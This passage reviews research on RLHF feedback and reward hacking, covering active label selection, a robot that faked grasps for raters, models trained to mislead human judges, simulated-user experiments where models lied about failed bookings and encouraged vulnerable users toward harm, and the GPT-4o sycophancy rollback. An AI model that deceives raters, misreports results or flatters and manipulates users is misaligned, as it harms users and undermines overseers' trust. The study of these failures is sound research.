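Developers can also try to get more out of each label. Asghari and colleagues compared several ways of using the same number of labels. Their offline baseline collects all its labels on the original model's responses before it trains the policy. A periodic version, much like Wolf and colleagues' best design, trains a new reward model and a new policy after every 25,600 labels, using everything collected so far. The online versions update both models after every 64 labels.

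With the same number of labels, all the versions that kept labeling new responses did much better than the baseline. This supports the conclusion from Wolf and colleagues' experiment that it matters which policy wrote the labeled responses.

The most efficient version also chose which responses to compare. Its reward model has 100 extra output networks, or heads, on top of one shared language model. Each head combines a network that keeps its random starting weights with one that learns from the labels, so the heads tend to disagree where the labels have not yet settled the matter. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. Every head $z$ predicts the probability that a rater would prefer one response to the other, and the method sends the rater the pair with the greatest variance in those predictions:

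$$\arg\max_{A,B}\ \mathrm{Var}_z\left[P_z(A \succ B)\right]$$

If all 100 heads give response A a 50% chance of winning, the variance is zero, because every head predicts that a rater is equally likely to choose either response. If half of the heads give it 90% and the other half give it 10%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16, and a label would show which half is right. In one example, the policy had to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

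With fewer than 20,000 labels, this version matched the offline baseline with 200,000. At $1 per label, the low end of Lambert's estimate, that would save at least $180,000. But the choice of comparisons doesn't explain all of the improvement, since the method also updates both models continually and adds a small positive constant to each training signal. Without that constant, the online runs improved for a while and then collapsed.

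The labels came from a reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, that Google had trained on real human feedback. The model converted its scores for the two responses into a probability and used it to choose between them at random, so the labels were noisy, as human ones are. The same model calculated the win rates on 1,000 new prompts, so a response that exploited this model's errors would have counted as a success.

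The tenfold saving is a measurement, but the larger figures are extrapolations. Asghari and colleagues project that a million labels would do the work of a billion offline ones, a thousandfold saving. They fitted each method's win rate with

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each method. Their training set had 200,000 prompts with one label each, so a billion labels is 5,000 times more than they had.

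The projection is very sensitive to $b$. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the online method as for the baseline. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. Earlier work on choosing labels reported savings of two to five times.

### Does uncertainty point to exploits?

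An exploit is a response that the reward model scores too highly, and the model's uncertainty about that response may be low. If all 100 heads have learned to score longer answers higher, they will all rank a padded answer above a short one. The variance will be low, so the method will probably send the rater a different pair.

The shared language model creates a second blind spot. The heads receive only its internal summary of a response. If that summary is the same for a real quotation and an invented one, every head scores the two responses equally and gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The variance between the heads' predictions is then zero, even if a person could easily tell the responses apart.

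Choosing uncertain pairs can still uncover exploits that are new to the reward model. The heads may well disagree about a policy's first odd responses, and a label at that point could stop such responses from becoming more common. Bukharin and colleagues' adversary used similar disagreements between two reward models, but it was trained to produce them, whereas this method only picks from 16 ordinary responses. Asghari and colleagues report win rates, which don't measure how many exploits the labels corrected.

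Even ordinary learning does not always benefit. Christiano and colleagues had also sent raters the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most, and found that this made the results worse in some tasks.

A method can also take uncertainty into account but collect comparisons that don't reduce it. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyzes an existing method called VPO, which favors responses that might turn out to be very good. In the paper's example, one of three possible responses has a true reward of 1 and the other two have a reward of 0. VPO may keep drawing the two bad responses because it is uncertain how they compare with the good one. But raters are then asked to compare the two bad responses with each other, which doesn't show how either compares with the good one.

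Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, VPO stays at least half a point below the best achievable value for up to $\frac{1}{2}e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With $r_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that is about 11,000 rounds.

The proposed solution is to compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The proof covers only a simple setting with a fixed list of responses and no prompts, but the idea seems relevant to exploits. Once every response from a policy uses the same trick, comparing two of them can't show that the trick is bad, but an older policy's response gives the rater something better to choose.

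*RewardUQ* (2026) distinguishes this use of uncertainty from a second one, discouraging the policy from writing responses whose rewards are uncertain. The second use needs no new labels, but it offers little protection where the reward model is wrong and its estimated uncertainty is low.

### Errors that more labels reinforce

Retraining the reward model relies on people recognizing bad responses. It fails when labelers choose responses that only look right, and Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand as an example.

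Christiano and colleagues tried to train a robot to grasp an object, using raters who judged its attempts from video. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The raters correctly judged how the clips looked, so more labels of the same kind would have reinforced this behavior.

If 60% of raters prefer a fake grasp to a clumsy real attempt, the Bradley-Terry formula scores the fake grasp higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points. More labels make that estimate more precise but don't move it toward the truth. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes in their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. This helps with occasional slips but not with an illusion that affects most raters in the same way.

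OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

(People's judgments were sometimes better than the official reward. In the racing game Enduro, raters tended to reward any progress toward passing other cars, and the resulting policy outperformed one trained on the game's own score.)

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Language models' answers are harder for raters to judge, because checking an answer can take much longer than reading it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF.

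In their first task, a model with 7 billion parameters answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of such arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs. During training, it was rewarded automatically when a program passed the two simplest of the tests that came with the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The rule's results had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person's ratings and another's.

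Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers and ten students judged the programs, with 250 questions for each task. They had three minutes for an answer and ten minutes for a program, and earned more for correct judgments. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong judgments, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
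|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so the approval mostly did not reflect better answers. The question-answering raters were not much better than chance before training, and they were worse than chance after the model was trained against the task-specific reward model.

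Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain this. Raters spent the full three minutes on answers both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF. In each setting, at least 71% of raters made more errors after RLHF. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

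After RLHF, the question-answering model supported wrong answers with more plausible invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming policy's programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test a rater wrote. It had received no feedback from these raters, or from any reward model trained on human labels, but it still misled them because its automatic reward had the same weakness as their checks. Adv-RM's attacks, by contrast, transferred poorly from one reward model to another.

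### A dispute about the experiment

The question-answering results are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they first appear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models received the question, options and argument, but not the passage. Their scores could therefore reflect how right an argument sounded, but not whether the passage supported it.

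The policy was also missing most of each passage. The code cut passages to fewer than 500 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, about 98% of the policy's answers were the same letter. Without the needed information, a policy can't learn to be right more often, so the main thing it can still improve is how persuasive it is.

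They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They switched to a newer language model that could handle long texts and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it stayed near 50%.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but one of their results suggests that the choice of language model or the reasoning step also mattered. When they truncated the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

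They did not repeat the human study, so they haven't shown whether people would still find the new model's wrong answers more convincing. They also didn't rerun the programming experiment. The original experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

Wen and colleagues replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that truncation is common in RLHF software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

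That is a fair description of some real labeling. But the raters in the study did have the passage, if only for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. The experiment is good evidence of what happens when nothing in the training loop can check the facts, but much weaker evidence of how often policies mislead raters when the reward model and the policy both have the information they need.

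### Learning from users' ratings

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimizing for approval can teach a model to mislead people. They consider ratings from a chatbot's own users a clearer danger than labels from paid raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied that danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where they trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

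In each round, the current policy talked with simulated users, another language model rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the policy directly on the well-rated and badly rated ones, without a reward model. Every round therefore produced new feedback on the policy's latest behavior. This should prevent errors from out-of-date labels, but it can't prevent errors in the ratings themselves.

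Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although training began with a chat model that had already had safety training. In one setting, the booking tool returned an error when the model tried to book a trip. Users couldn't see the tool's output and gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users who wanted to take drugs or commit theft rated encouragement highly, so the model learned to encourage them.

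Realistically, not all users would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting respond well to harmful encouragement. They gave these users background details that suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in these users while giving everyone else suitable advice. It still did this when the background details didn't directly describe the users as gullible.

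Such narrow targeting is hard to detect. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests are even less likely to reveal the behavior if they lack the cues that trigger it. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Users' messages gave this policy access to information about its raters, which RLHF policies rarely have. Paid raters are usually anonymous to the model, so training can reinforce only tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal personal details in conversation, and a policy can learn which details predict a good rating for bad behavior.

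The researchers tried to fix this by having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but it learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Retraining KataGo similarly blocked one exploit but left another possible.

All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues accept that some of the simulated ratings were unrealistic. The experiment shows that a policy can find and target a small group of users who reward harmful behavior, but not how many real users would reward it.

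### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says user ratings can favor agreeable answers. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

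Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to training. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both. OpenAI's release process had no test specifically for sycophancy, and the company added one afterward.

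This case shows that a reward based on user approval can contribute to a serious failure in a widely used product, even at a company with many other checks. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how much weight the new signal had, how many ratings it drew on or how many responses the reward system scored. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether the sycophancy appeared after a few thousand queries or many millions.

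The cause is also uncertain, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and says only that each may have played a part. Training the same model without the ratings would be the most direct way to measure their effect, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

Public cases are also likely to be the obvious ones. OpenAI noticed this failure within days of releasing the model to ChatGPT's users at large. If the model had flattered only the 2% of users who rewarded flattery, the failure would have been much harder to notice, and OpenAI might never have rolled the model back.
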